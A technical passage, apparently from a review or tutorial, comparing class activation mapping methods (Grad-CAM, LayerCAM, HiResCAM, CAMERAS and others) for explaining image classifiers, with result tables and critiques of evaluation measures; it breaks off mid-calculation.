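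The full method, Extended-CAM, makes a second change. Instead of one averaged gradient per channel, it multiplies each cell of each feature map by its own gradient and adds up the products, without a ReLU. To test the method, Kim and colleagues used each heatmap to mask photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, dimming the pixels that the map rated as unimportant. Average Drop is the average percentage of its confidence that the network loses when it gets the masked picture, so lower is better. (It is a questionable measure, partly because masked pictures look unlike the ones the network trained on.)

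Extended-CAM maps tend to be wider than the others, so they hide less of the picture and have an advantage on this test. Kim and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which every method kept the half of the pixels with the highest values. The table includes Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights each channel based on its positive gradients.

| Method | Average Drop, dimmed by the heatmap (%) | Average Drop, top half of pixels kept (%) |
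| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM | 46.56 | 47.94 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 36.84 | 45.60 |
| Extended-CAM | 21.89 | 39.86 |

Extended-CAM's lead over Grad-CAM shrinks from 24.7 points to 8.1 when all the masks have the same area. About two thirds of the original lead seems to have come from its masks covering less of the image.

The remaining 8.1 points come from changing the weights and the upsampling together, but Kim and colleagues also scored the other combinations of the two, again keeping half of the pixels.

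| Weights | Bilinear upsampling | Gaussian upsampling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grad-CAM, one per channel | 47.94 | 43.64 |
| Grad-CAM++, one per channel | 45.60 | 47.79 |
| Extended-CAM, one per cell | 79.23 | 39.86 |

Applied to Grad-CAM, Gaussian upsampling alone lowers the drop by 4.3 points, and changing the weights as well lowers it by another 3.8. But changing only the weights raises the drop by 31.3 points. The new weights help only when the map is blurred afterwards, so no fixed share of the gain can be attributed to them. Gaussian upsampling doesn't reliably help either, since it makes Grad-CAM++ slightly worse.

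Kim and colleagues explain this pattern by smoothness. Averaging the gradients already smooths Grad-CAM's map, so Gaussian upsampling smooths it again, while per-cell weights with bilinear upsampling give no smoothing. The max pooling after VGG-16's last convolution probably contributes to the very poor score of 79.23. It leaves most cells with a zero gradient, which likely makes a map with per-cell weights speckled, and a speckled mask cuts the picture into fragments.

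The Extended-CAM paper concludes that the right amount of smoothing is the width of the effective receptive field. Its experiments don't establish this, because they include no scores for a narrower or wider Gaussian, which might do just as well. The results also cover only VGG-16.

### A network that ignores the bottom of its last map

A network built by Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* shows how far a cell's receptive field extends beyond its block. They removed VGG-16's final pooling layer, so that the 14 by 14 feature maps feed directly into the first fully connected layer, and permanently set that layer's weights for the lowest nine rows of cells to zero. As a result, only the top five rows can affect the class scores.

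The network still works quite well. Its top prediction is right for 66.5% of ImageNet validation images, compared with 71.5% for the same network without the block.

Nine of the map's 14 rows (64%) would cover the lowest 144 rows of pixels in the image when enlarged by a factor of 16. But Taimeskhanov and colleagues traced the connections back through the network and found that only the lowest 54 rows of pixels, 24% of the image, have no effect on the output.

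The other 90 rows of pixels get through because each convolution also takes input from the row below. With a 3 by 3 kernel, a cell in the fifth row draws on the sixth row of the previous layer. Each further convolution on the way back to the image adds one more row, though a row covers fewer pixels in earlier blocks.

| Block of VGG-16 | Convolutions | Pixels per row of cells | Pixels added below |
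| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3 | 16 | 48 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 24 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The five connected rows cover the top 80 pixel rows, and the convolutions extend their reach by 90, to 170. This leaves 224 − 170 = 54 pixel rows out of reach. The receptive-field formulas in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* give the same answer.

This network shows how misleading the dark part of a heatmap can be. Taimeskhanov and colleagues applied several methods to it, including HiResCAM, which multiplies each cell by its own gradient as Extended-CAM does. The gradient is exactly zero in the nine disconnected rows, so HiResCAM's map is zero there too. After enlargement it is dark from the 89th row of pixels down. (The fifth row of cells ends at pixel 80, and bilinear interpolation carries its values another 8 pixels, to the centre of the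 sixth row.)

| Rows of pixels | Can they affect the class score? | Enlarged HiResCAM map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 88 | yes | may be bright |
| 89 to 170 | yes | always dark |
| 171 to 224 | no | always dark |

The map is dark over 61% of the image, including 82 rows of pixels that the network can use, from the 89th to the 170th. The top rows of this band may matter a good deal. If the effective receptive field is about as wide as the one Kim and colleagues measured in the ordinary VGG-16, pixels in the 89th row influence the fifth row of cells nearly 90% as much as pixels at the centre of its receptive fields do. By the 170th row, this falls to about 1%.

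Bright areas can't safely be taken literally either. Grad-CAM highlighted parts of the bottom strip that can't affect the score, but this happens because it averages gradients, not because the map is enlarged.

### Checkerboard maps

In some networks the receptive field has gaps. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) report that CAM maps from DeepLab, a segmentation network, show a checkerboard-like pattern even when the picture contains one object in one place. They attribute the pattern to DeepLab's strides and to its dilated convolutions, which leave gaps between the positions a kernel reads. They don't measure how strong the pattern is.

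With a dilation of 2, a kernel three weights wide spans five positions but reads only the first, third and fifth. If only position 10 in a row is active, the output cells at positions 8, 10 and 12 can respond to it, but those at 9 and 11 can't. A second layer with the same dilation extends the response to positions 6 to 14 but still skips the odd ones. In two dimensions, these gaps produce a regular pattern of dots, which an overlay could show as several separate spots on the photograph.

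Gradients can produce a similar pattern without any dilation. *Checkerboard-Artifact-Free Image-Enhancement Network Considering Local and Global Features* (2020) attributes this pattern to the backward pass through layers with a stride, such as those that shrink the grid in ResNet-50. A kernel three cells wide that moves two cells at a time covers every second cell twice and the others once. The gradient at a cell is a sum over the kernel positions that cover it, so it tends to alternate between neighbours.

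This pattern affects heatmaps with a separate weight for each cell more than it affects Grad-CAM, which averages it away. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) tested three ways of reducing the pattern in networks trained on ImageNet. All three lowered the gradient's total variation (the summed difference between neighbouring cells) at every layer. Any blurring lowers total variation, so this result alone doesn't show that the smoother maps are more faithful to the network.

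### Reading the edge of a blob

The apparent edge of a blob depends heavily on the colour scale. In the example with one active cell, a reader who sees everything above 0.8 as "hot" would put the edge 6 pixels from the centre, measured horizontally. With a threshold of 0.5, the distance would be 16 pixels, and with 0.2, about 26. For CAM's localization test, Zhou and colleagues drew a box around the largest connected region above 20% of the map's maximum. Under that rule, a single active cell 32 pixels wide gets a box about 51 pixels wide.

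A blob that ends exactly where a bird's wing ends means very little, because the interpolation does not use the wing's outline and a different threshold would move the edge. A blob that covers only half the wing also does not show that the network ignored the other half.

Enlarging the map assumes that each cell describes its own block of the image. Mucsányi and colleagues write that enlarging has no theoretical justification. A segmentation network learns from a label for each pixel, which pushes each cell to describe the area around it, but an ordinary classifier learns only from a label for the whole image. Mucsányi and colleagues add that the maps still do fairly well in tests of whether they reflect what the network used, and that the cases in which a map misses the decisive pixels entirely are rather artificial.

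A blob in a bilinear map is therefore reasonable evidence of the general area that mattered, such as the bird rather than the branch on the other side of the picture. Viewing the map with nearest-neighbour interpolation first helps, because the visible squares make it hard to read too much into the edges. To test whether the network used something just outside a blob, the reader can cover that part of the photograph and check whether the class score changes.

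## Getting a finer last-layer map by changing the network or the input

Interpolation adds pixels to a heatmap but no information. A user can get more real values from the last layer by altering the network so that it shrinks its feature maps less, or by feeding it a larger image. This is still necessary with newer classifiers. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) notes that Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S, which all use transformer layers, end in 7 by 7 feature maps for a 224-pixel image.

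### Removing the last layers

Zhou and colleagues found that CAM located objects better when the last convolutional layer had a finer grid, so they cut three networks short where the grid was still 13 or 14 cells wide. They removed all of AlexNet's and VGG's layers after the last convolution. GoogLeNet already had the global average pooling and class weights that CAM requires, but they removed its final convolutional blocks to get a 14 by 14 grid instead of a 7 by 7 one. They then gave each network a new convolutional layer with 1,024 channels, global average pooling and a layer of class weights, and trained it further on 1.3 million ImageNet images.

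Localization in the table counts as correct if the predicted class is right and a box drawn around the hot region overlaps the true box well enough.

| Network | New grid | Classification error, original (%) | Classification error, shortened (%) | Localization error, shortened (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GoogLeNet | 14 × 14 | 31.9 | 35.0 | 56.40 |
| VGG | 14 × 14 | 31.2 | 33.4 | 57.20 |
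| AlexNet | 13 × 13 | 42.6 | 51.1 | 67.19 |

AlexNet suffered most, and two additional convolutional layers brought its classification error back down to 44.9%.

GoogLeNet is the only network whose CAM results can be compared before and after shortening. The original had a localization error of 60.09%, higher than the shortened network's, although it classified objects better. Since a wrong class counts as a localization failure, the boxes improved by more than the localization errors suggest. Among correctly classified pictures, the share with a good box rose from about 59% to 67%. Zhou and colleagues credit the finer grid, which is plausible, but the shortened network also has fewer of the old layers and a new one, and the comparison includes no 7 by 7 network with the same new layer.

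The finer map also explains the shortened network rather than the original. The original GoogLeNet is 3.1 points more accurate, so on at least 3.1% of the validation images it is right and the shortened network is wrong. For AlexNet, the figure is at least 8.5%. A heatmap from the shortened network can't explain the original's answers on those images, and even where the two networks agree, they may rely on different parts of the image.

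### Smaller strides and dilated kernels

In *Dilated Residual Networks*, Yu, Koltun and Funkhouser (2017) objected to removing layers. They kept every layer and changed the stride at the start of a ResNet's third and fourth stages from 2 to 1, which enlarges the last grid from 7 by 7 to 28 by 28.

On its own, this change would shrink the receptive fields of later cells. Neighbouring cells in the fourth stage are now 8 pixels apart instead of 32, so an ordinary 3 by 3 kernel would cover much less of the picture. Yu and colleagues compensated with dilation. A kernel with a dilation of 4 reads every fourth cell, so its inputs are again 32 pixels apart. In the third stage, where the spacing drops from 16 pixels to 8, a dilation of 2 is enough.

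If the weights stay the same, the converted network reproduces the original 49 values at every fourth row and column. The network's layers compute the 735 new values between them, so they are not interpolated. The class score still changes because it is now an average over 784 cells instead of 49, so the conversion produces a different classifier even with the same weights.

Yu and colleagues trained their networks in the dilated form from the start, and classification improved.

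| Network | Classification error, ordinary (%) | Classification error, dilated (%) | Localization error, ordinary (%) | Localization error, dilated (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 30.43 | 28.00 | 61.5 | 54.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 27.73 | 24.81 | 58.7 | 55.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 24.01 | 22.94 | 55.7 | 54.0 |

Giving ResNet-50's map sixteen times as many cells lowered the localization error by only 1.7 points, partly because classification improved. The test is lenient because a box passes if its intersection over union with the true box is above 0.5, so a map can pass without showing any detail. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) adds that coarse, smooth maps may score better on measures of how much of the heatmap falls on the object.

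Dilation has two costs. Each doubling of a grid's width quadruples the memory for its feature maps, and the gaps in the kernels can produce the checkerboard patterns described earlier. To remove the patterns, Yu and colleagues replaced an early max pooling layer with convolutions and added layers with smaller dilation at the end. Their 26-layer version of ResNet-18 reached a localization error of 52.3%, which beats the dilated ResNet-50 even though it classifies slightly worse. (The added layers also nearly doubled its number of weights.)

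Researchers often use these conversions for weakly supervised segmentation, in which a network learns to outline objects from images that have only image-level labels. A classifier's heatmaps supply the first rough outlines. *Wider or Deeper* (2016) describes how to convert a trained network by setting the stride of a block's first convolution to 1 and raising the dilation of the layers after it. *Learning Pixel-level Semantic Affinity with Image-level Supervision for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2018) converts ResNet-38 this way, so the last grid is an eighth of the image's width instead of a thirty-second. *Weakly Supervised Learning of Instance Segmentation with Inter-pixel Relations* (2019) changes only the last stride of ResNet-50, which gives a grid a sixteenth of the image's width.

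Dilation can also be used to enlarge the highlighted region instead of refining the grid. *Revisiting Dilated Convolution* (2018) uses parallel blocks with dilations of 3, 6 and 9 to spread the heatmap from an object's most distinctive part to the rest of it. The larger region helps outline the object but provides little evidence of what the classifier relied on.

Segmentation uses a heatmap only as a starting point for outlines, so it hardly matters which classifier the map explains. But someone checking a classifier that is already in use needs a map that explains that classifier. A converted network provides one only if it replaces the original.

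A later method, F-CAM, attaches a trained decoder to the classifier to produce a full-size map. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, reports that F-CAM gives better boundaries but that its decoder needs its own training and uses prior assumptions about images. A sharp edge in such a map may therefore come from the decoder.

### CAMERAS: several sizes of the same picture

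Enlarging the input leaves the network's weights alone. ResNet-50 produces a last grid of 14 by 14 cells for a 448-pixel image and 32 by 32 for a 1,000-pixel one. *CAMERAS*, published in 2021, combines the results from several sizes:

1. Classify the original picture and note the predicted class.
2. Enlarge the picture to a series of sizes, up to about 1,000 by 1,000 pixels in seven steps.
3. Classify each enlarged copy, and discard any copy for which the predicted class changes.
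4. For each remaining copy, take the last layer's feature maps and the gradient of the class score at each of their cells. Resize both to the dimensions of the original picture with bilinear interpolation.
5. Average the feature maps over the copies, and average the gradients separately.
6. Multiply each averaged feature map by its averaged gradients, pixel by pixel. Add up the products over all channels, set negative values to zero and normalize.

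(The update rule printed in the paper's algorithm passes 1,000 pixels at the fourth step, so the actual sizes were presumably spaced more evenly.)

If $\bar{A}^k$ is the averaged feature map of channel $k$, $\bar{G}^k$ the averaged gradients and $\odot$ multiplication pixel by pixel, the map before normalization is

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \bar{G}^k \odot \bar{A}^k \right)$$

CAMERAS averages over input sizes instead of over cells, which is supposed to reduce the noise in the gradients while keeping the differences between cells.

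On ResNet-50 there are no differences to keep, since the gradient at the last stage is $w^c_k / Z$ at every cell. Only $Z$ changes with the size of the picture, so

$$L^c \propto \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k w^c_k \bar{A}^k \right)$$

This is the average of the ordinary CAMs at the different sizes, with negative values set to zero. Any improvement over Grad-CAM on this network must come from the larger images and the averaging, not from the separate weights.

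The main test of CAMERAS was the pointing game, which counts a hit when the brightest point of the map falls on an object of the chosen class. The table gives the percentage of hits on PASCAL VOC 2007 and COCO, including their harder subsets. COCO's photographs contain many small objects.

| Method | VOC, all | VOC, harder | COCO, all | COCO, harder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the centre of the picture | 69.6 | 42.4 | 27.8 | 19.5 |
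| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 86.6 | 74.0 | 54.2 | 49.0 |
| CAMERAS, VGG-16 | 86.2 | 76.2 | 55.4 | 50.7 |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 90.4 | 82.3 | 57.3 | 52.3 |
| CAMERAS, ResNet-50 | 94.2 | 88.8 | 69.9 | 66.4 |

The gains on ResNet-50 are large, especially on COCO, where the hit rate rises by 12.6 points. On VGG-16 the gains are small, and on the full VOC set CAMERAS does slightly worse than Grad-CAM. The separate weights should help most on VGG-16, because its gradients vary from cell to cell, so they don't seem to contribute much. The gains more likely come from enlarging the picture, which makes small objects easier for the network to detect.

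The scores are weak evidence of sharpness because they depend only on the brightest point, and always choosing the centre already gets 69.6% on VOC. The CAMERAS paper acknowledges this and proposes a second measure, the network's confidence on the masked picture divided by the map's average brightness. For ResNet, CAMERAS scores 3.20 and Grad-CAM scores 2.33. But dividing by brightness directly raises the score of a compact map, so using the measure partly presupposes that smaller bright regions are better.

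CAMERAS also passes a weight randomization test, in which random numbers replace the trained weights layer by layer, starting at the output. The evidence is a figure for a ResNet, where the map changes as soon as the last layer's weights are randomized. This change is almost guaranteed because those weights multiply the feature maps directly in the formula above. The test shows that the map depends on the trained network, but not that the fine detail is correct.

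### Sizes the network didn't train on

The main objection to CAMERAS is that a network trained on 224-pixel pictures may behave differently on 1,000-pixel ones. The paper infers from its interpolation lemma that larger inputs can only make the map more accurate. This assumes that the network computes the same thing at every size, only on a finer grid. But the receptive field stays the same size in pixels. In ResNet-50 it is 483 pixels wide, less than half the width of a 1,000-pixel picture, so no cell's receptive field can cover the whole picture.

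*Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* (Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues, 2019) measured how well a ResNet-50 trained at 224 pixels classifies images of other sizes.

| Input width (pixels) | 64 | 128 | 224 | 288 | 320 | 384 | 448 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy (%) | 29.4 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 78.4 | 78.3 | 77.7 | 76.6 |

Enlarging the input moderately improves accuracy a little. Training usually uses random crops that enlarge objects, so objects look about 20% smaller on average at test time. Enlarging the test image by a quarter, from 224 to 280 pixels, restores their size. Beyond that, accuracy falls slowly, and at 448 pixels it is still within half a point of its value at 224.

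So the objection is weak when the input doubles in size, but stronger at the top of the CAMERAS range, which is more than twice that doubled size. Touvron and colleagues also found that as the input grows, the values after the pooling layer shift out of the range that the class weights were fitted to. They call this a domain shift and correct it by training the last layers further. Doing so for a heatmap would bring back the problem of explaining an altered network.

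Discarding copies whose predicted class changes removes the worst cases, but it misses copies that get the same label for a different reason. For example, the network may recognize a dog by its whole body at one size and by its nose at another. There is some evidence that this happens. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) observed in *Self-supervised Scale Equivariant Network for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* that CAM maps spill into the background around small objects but shrink to the most distinctive part of large ones, such as a dog's head or a car's wheel. An enlarged picture may therefore give a tighter map partly because the network has switched from the whole object to one of its parts.

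The same group, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), measured how size affects the maps themselves in *Self-supervised Equivariant Attention Mechanism for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation*. They computed CAM maps for PASCAL VOC 2012 at four scales and compared them with hand-drawn outlines. They tested a normally trained network and one trained to give consistent maps across sizes, which also had a module that refines the maps.

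| Scale of the input | mIoU, normal training | mIoU, consistency training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 40.17 | 49.35 |
| 1 | 46.10 | 51.57 |
| 1.5 | 47.51 | 52.25 |
| 2 | 46.12 | 49.79 |
| all four combined | 47.43 | 55.41 |

With normal training, doubling the scale quadruples the number of cells but doesn't change the score. Most VOC pictures are about 500 pixels long, and the network was trained on pictures whose longer side was between 448 and 768 pixels before cropping. At the best scale, 1.5, most VOC pictures fall within that range, while at 0.5 and 2 they fall outside it. Combining all four scales does no better than using the best one after normal training, but it helps by about 3 points after consistency training. Training on a wider range of sizes alone, from 224 to 768 pixels, lowered the normal network's score slightly, to 46.72.

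These results are compatible with the pointing-game scores, because a larger input image can put the map's brightest point on a small object more reliably without making the map follow the object's outline any better.

### Patches of the training size

*SESS* (Tursun, Denman and colleagues, 2022) enlarges the picture but keeps the network's input at a familiar size. It resizes the picture to as many as 12 sizes, up to about four times the original width, and cuts each version into patches of 224 by 224 pixels. The network produces a heatmap for each patch. Normalization gives even a patch of empty sky a bright spot, so SESS multiplies each map by the patch's score for the chosen class. It then puts the maps back in their places in the picture and averages the values where they overlap.

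Tursun and colleagues tested this by adding or deleting pixels in the order of the map's values and tracking the class score. With Grad-CAM on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, results improved as they added sizes, levelled off after five and stopped improving at ten. The method needs many more runs of the network, though a filter can drop patches with low class scores. In one example, the filter kept 4 of 303 patches.

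Each patch has the right number of pixels, but a dog that filled the original picture now spans several patches, so the network has to classify an ear or a leg without the rest of the animal. The 2026 review describes another method, Augmented Grad-CAM, which combines coarse maps from transformed copies of a picture into one finer map.

More cells don't guarantee a better map when the input is small, either. *MalariAI* (2026), a system for classifying malaria parasites in blood smears, uses crops of 64 by 64 pixels, so its network's last layer has only about 2 by 2 cells. The researchers used an earlier target layer to get a 4 by 4 grid. Two neighbouring blocks had that grid, but only the deeper one put clearly more of the heatmap inside the parasite's box than expected by chance, by 3 to 8 percentage points depending on the parasite's stage.

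## LayerCAM: weighting each position separately

An earlier target layer gives a heatmap more cells without changing the network or the picture. Grad-CAM makes poor use of those cells, partly because it averages each channel's gradients into a single weight. LayerCAM instead gives every cell of every feature map its own weight. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *LayerCAM* (2021) to get reliable heatmaps from different layers and combine rough location from late layers with fine detail from early ones.

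As before, $g^k_{ij}$ is the gradient of the class score at row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$. The weight of that cell is the positive part of its gradient, and the heatmap adds up the weighted values over all channels:

$$w^k_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(g^k_{ij}\right), \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k w^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}\right)$$

If the target layer ends with a ReLU, the feature maps contain no negative values. Every product is then zero or positive, and the outer ReLU has no effect.

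Suppose a single channel has the value 4 in two opposite corners of a 2 by 2 feature map, with a gradient of +1 in one corner and −1 in the other.

| Cell | Value | Gradient | Grad-CAM map | LayerCAM map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| top left | 4 | +1 | 0 | 4 |
| top right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| bottom right | 4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The average gradient is 0, so Grad-CAM gives the channel no weight and its map is blank. LayerCAM marks the corner where a stronger response would raise the score. In the earlier example, Grad-CAM made the striped fence as bright as the cat's back, but LayerCAM gives the back 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 and the fence 0.

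### Rescaling and combining the stages

Maps from early layers tend to have small values, and a late-layer map would drown them out. LayerCAM therefore rescales the early maps before combining them:

$$\hat{L}^c_{ij} = \tanh\left(\frac{\gamma \, L^c_{ij}}{\max L^c}\right)$$

Dividing the map by its largest value scales it to between 0 and 1. With the usual setting $\gamma = 2$, the hyperbolic tangent then raises weak and moderate values relative to the strongest one, mapping 0.1 to 0.20, 0.5 to 0.76 and 1 to 0.96.

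After enlarging the maps to a common size, LayerCAM takes the largest value at each position. A pixel with 0.3 in the late map and 0.7 in an early one gets 0.7. This keeps thin structures that the late map misses, but a dark area in the late map can't cancel a false bright spot from an early one.

pytorch-grad-cam averages the maps instead of taking the maximum, and Dong and colleagues add them. Two multi-layer "LayerCAM" maps of the same picture can therefore differ even if the network and layers are the same.

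### How much the early stages help

Jiang and colleagues used LayerCAM to localize and segment objects with networks trained only on image labels, and to find defects. They concluded that its maps were more effective and reliable than those of existing methods.

*Region-CAM* (2025) reports that its method gets both the class and the box right for 51.7% of ImageNet validation images, 4.5 points more than LayerCAM, which puts LayerCAM at about 47.2%. CAM on Zhou and colleagues' shortened VGG reached 42.8%. The networks and the rules for drawing boxes may differ, so the whole gap between LayerCAM and CAM can't be attributed to the heatmap method.

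The segmentation tests by Dong and colleagues separate the effects better because all methods used the same VGG-16. Adding the early stages raised LayerCAM's scores on both PASCAL VOC and the surface defects, and precision and recall show where the gains came from.

| Method | Stages | Precision, VOC (%) | Recall, VOC (%) | Precision, defects (%) | Recall, defects (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
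| Grad-CAM | 5 | 40.93 | 42.02 | 27.79 | 77.63 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 5 | 47.75 | 27.43 | 34.75 | 50.31 |
| LayerCAM | 5 | 43.41 | 43.0 | 21.67 | 79.14 |
| LayerCAM | 1 to 5 | 52.07 | 45.3 | 31.8 | 76.12 |

The early stages mostly help by removing background from the marked region. Precision rises by 9 to 10 points on both sets of pictures, while recall changes by only 2 or 3. There are no scores for leaving out one stage at a time, so it's unclear which of the four early stages contributes most.

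At stage 5 alone, LayerCAM barely beats plain Grad-CAM on VOC and does worse on the defects. Truncated Grad-CAM at $\delta = 0$ is a fairer comparison because both methods discard negative gradients. Their weights differ only in that truncated Grad-CAM averages the remaining gradients.

| Pictures and stages | Averaged positive gradients (mIoU) | LayerCAM (mIoU) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VOC, stage 5 | 26.23 | 26.14 |
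| VOC, stages 1 to 5 | 26.87 | 30.83 |
| Defects, stages 1 to 5 | 33.01 | 28.92 |

On ordinary photographs, separate weights make no difference at the last stage but add about 4 points once the early stages are included. This is good evidence for the main idea behind LayerCAM. On the surface defects, separate weights lower the score by about 4 points, so the idea doesn't hold for every kind of picture.

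Grad-CAM++ is a poor stand-in for averaged positive gradients in this test, so it doesn't work well as a second check. *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients* (2022) argues that the method amounts to averaging the positive gradients, which is what truncated Grad-CAM does at $\delta = 0$. But Grad-CAM++ scored only 20.32 on VOC at stage 5, almost 6 points less. Either the equivalence is looser than the title suggests or the implementations differ in some detail.

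### Laser damage and scattered maps

LayerCAM's largest reported lead over Grad-CAM comes from pictures of damaged optics. In *Continuous gradient fusion class activation mapping*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2024) photographed the large lenses and windows of a high-power laser, lighting them from the edge so that damage showed up as bright spots on a dark background. They trained VGG-16 to distinguish 128-pixel crops with damage from those without, and compared the heatmaps with hand-drawn outlines of the damage in 338 images.

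The table includes an older algorithm that looks for spots brighter than their surroundings and uses no neural network. False detections are the share of marked regions that aren't damage.

| Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | IoU (%) | False detections (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness algorithm | 63.39 | 99.27 | 37.21 | 41.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 7.12 | 97.95 | 7.10 | 5.51 |
| LayerCAM | 61.90 | 89.73 | 41.82 | 19.57 |
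| CG-CAM | 75.52 | 94.87 | 52.17 | 8.68 |

Grad-CAM's heatmap has only 8 by 8 cells because the feature map at VGG-16's last convolutional layer is 16 times smaller on each side than the 128-pixel crop. The regions it highlights cover the damage but also a lot of clean glass. They still produce few false detections because the test counts a region as correct if it overlaps real damage at all, and large regions easily do.

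LayerCAM's IoU is almost six times as high, but this comparison changes both the layers and the weights. The brightness algorithm, which uses no network, also comes within 5 points of LayerCAM. Early feature maps respond strongly to bright spots on a dark background, so LayerCAM would probably score well here even if its weights were fairly uninformative. Images with textured backgrounds, such as a cat in front of a striped fence, are a harder test.

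Han and colleagues found two faults in LayerCAM's maps. In early stages, large damage sites lit up only along their edges. This fits the small receptive fields in those stages, since the field of a cell in the middle of a large bright patch covers only bright pixels. The maps also broke single sites into scattered fragments, which the segmentation counted as several objects.

The fragments in LayerCAM's heatmaps have been attributed to max pooling, which leaves a zero gradient everywhere except at the largest value in each window. Grad-CAM averages these gradients, but LayerCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient. For example, if a window contains the values 5, 4, 3 and 0, and the gradient at the pooled cell is 0.6, LayerCAM gives the four cells 3, 0, 0 and 0.

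If the target layer were the pooling layer, LayerCAM would give the pooled cell 5 × 0.6 = 3, the same total. This holds for every channel and every window, so summing each 2 by 2 block of the 14 by 14 LayerCAM map at VGG-16's last convolution gives the 7 by 7 map after pooling. The extra cells show only where in each block the strongest responses were. Han and colleagues similarly describe LayerCAM's early-layer maps as low-resolution maps enlarged by filling in zeros.

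Their remedy, CG-CAM (continuous gradient CAM), spreads the gradient evenly over the window. Each of the four cells gets the weight 0.6/4 = 0.15, and the map values become 0.75, 0.6, 0.45 and 0. CG-CAM raised the IoU by 10.35 points and cut false detections by more than half. The printed CG-CAM formula also keeps negative gradients, so the spreading may not explain the whole improvement.

CG-CAM's maps are better outlines but not necessarily better explanations. The pooling layer discarded the 4 and the 3 in the forward pass, so small changes to them would not change the class score. LayerCAM correctly assigns zero to those two cells, while CG-CAM marks them.

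The full method of Han and colleagues adds the brightness of the original photograph to the map, to fill in large damage sites, and uses the last layer's Grad-CAM map to mask out stray light. The IoU rises to 63.78%, almost the same as the 63.87% of a segmentation network trained on hand-drawn outlines. This is an excellent result for finding damage, but it moves the map further from explaining the classifier, because the photograph's brightness is not evidence of what the classifier relied on.

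### HiResCAM and the cost of dropping negative gradients

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, had already removed the averaging from Grad-CAM. Their method multiplies each cell by its gradient and keeps the sign:

$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_k g^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}$$

HiResCAM then applies a ReLU and normalizes the map for display. Negative products can cancel positive ones within a cell before the ReLU, whereas LayerCAM discards negative gradients first.

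In any network that ends in one fully connected layer, the class score is a weighted sum of all the cells in the last convolutional layer's feature maps, plus a constant. The gradient at each cell is its weight, so multiplying the gradient by the activation gives exactly what that cell contributed to the score. Because HiResCAM keeps the negative gradients, the cells of its map at that layer always add up to the class score minus the constant.

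LayerCAM's cells don't add up to the correct total. In the example with opposite corners, the two contributions are +4 and −4. HiResCAM's cells correctly add up to 0, but LayerCAM's add up to 4. The displayed maps would still be identical, because the ReLU sets HiResCAM's −4 to 0. With a single channel, the displayed maps are always identical if the feature map has no negative values.

The displayed maps can differ when several channels are active in the same cell. The next table reuses the two-channel example from the Grad-CAM explanation, in which channel 1 supports the class and channel 2 counts against it.

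| Cell | Channel 1, value × gradient | Channel 2, value × gradient | LayerCAM | HiResCAM after ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| top left | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| top right | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| bottom left | 0 | −1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| bottom right | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

LayerCAM makes the top right cell four times as bright as HiResCAM does. If channel 2 contributed −1 there instead of −0.6, the cell would lower the score overall, but LayerCAM would still show 0.8.

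This affects even the last layer of ResNet-50, where HiResCAM, like Grad-CAM, gives the same map as CAM. Separate weights don't help there, because the gradient is constant within each feature map, but LayerCAM still drops every channel with a negative class weight. In the earlier bookshop example, it would ignore the channels for sky and road. The loss probably matters most for similar classes. A cat and a dog share channels for fur and eyes, and their maps differ partly because the dog channels count against "cat".

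So there is little reason to use LayerCAM at the last layer of a ResNet. The choice is harder at early layers, where the HiResCAM guarantee doesn't apply. In VGG-16, it doesn't apply even at the last convolution, because three fully connected layers follow. In a network made of convolutions, ReLUs, max pooling and fully connected layers, the products at any layer still add up to the score minus a remainder, which comes from the constants in all later layers. Because this remainder changes from image to image, the sum no longer divides the score neatly among the cells.

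Neither Dong and colleagues nor Han and colleagues tested HiResCAM, so their results don't show whether discarding negative gradients helps or hurts at early layers.

Draelos and Carin also compared HiResCAM with Grad-CAM on PASCAL VOC 2012 and found that Grad-CAM's bright regions were often bigger and rounder. In one picture, Grad-CAM made it look as if the network had recognized a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM showed that it had also used other parts of the picture. A map that spreads beyond the object can therefore be more faithful, even though it would score worse in a segmentation test.

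### Noise in early gradients

Weighting each cell separately passes the near-random variation of gradients in early layers into the map. Lee (2021) argues in *Relevance-CAM* that this variation, called gradient shattering, makes gradient-based heatmaps unsuitable for intermediate layers. Relevance-CAM instead gets its weights from layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the class score and divides it among the cells of each earlier layer in turn.

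A rough calculation shows how differently the methods handle noise. Suppose a layer has 64 channels, every activation is 1, and the gradients are pure, independent noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

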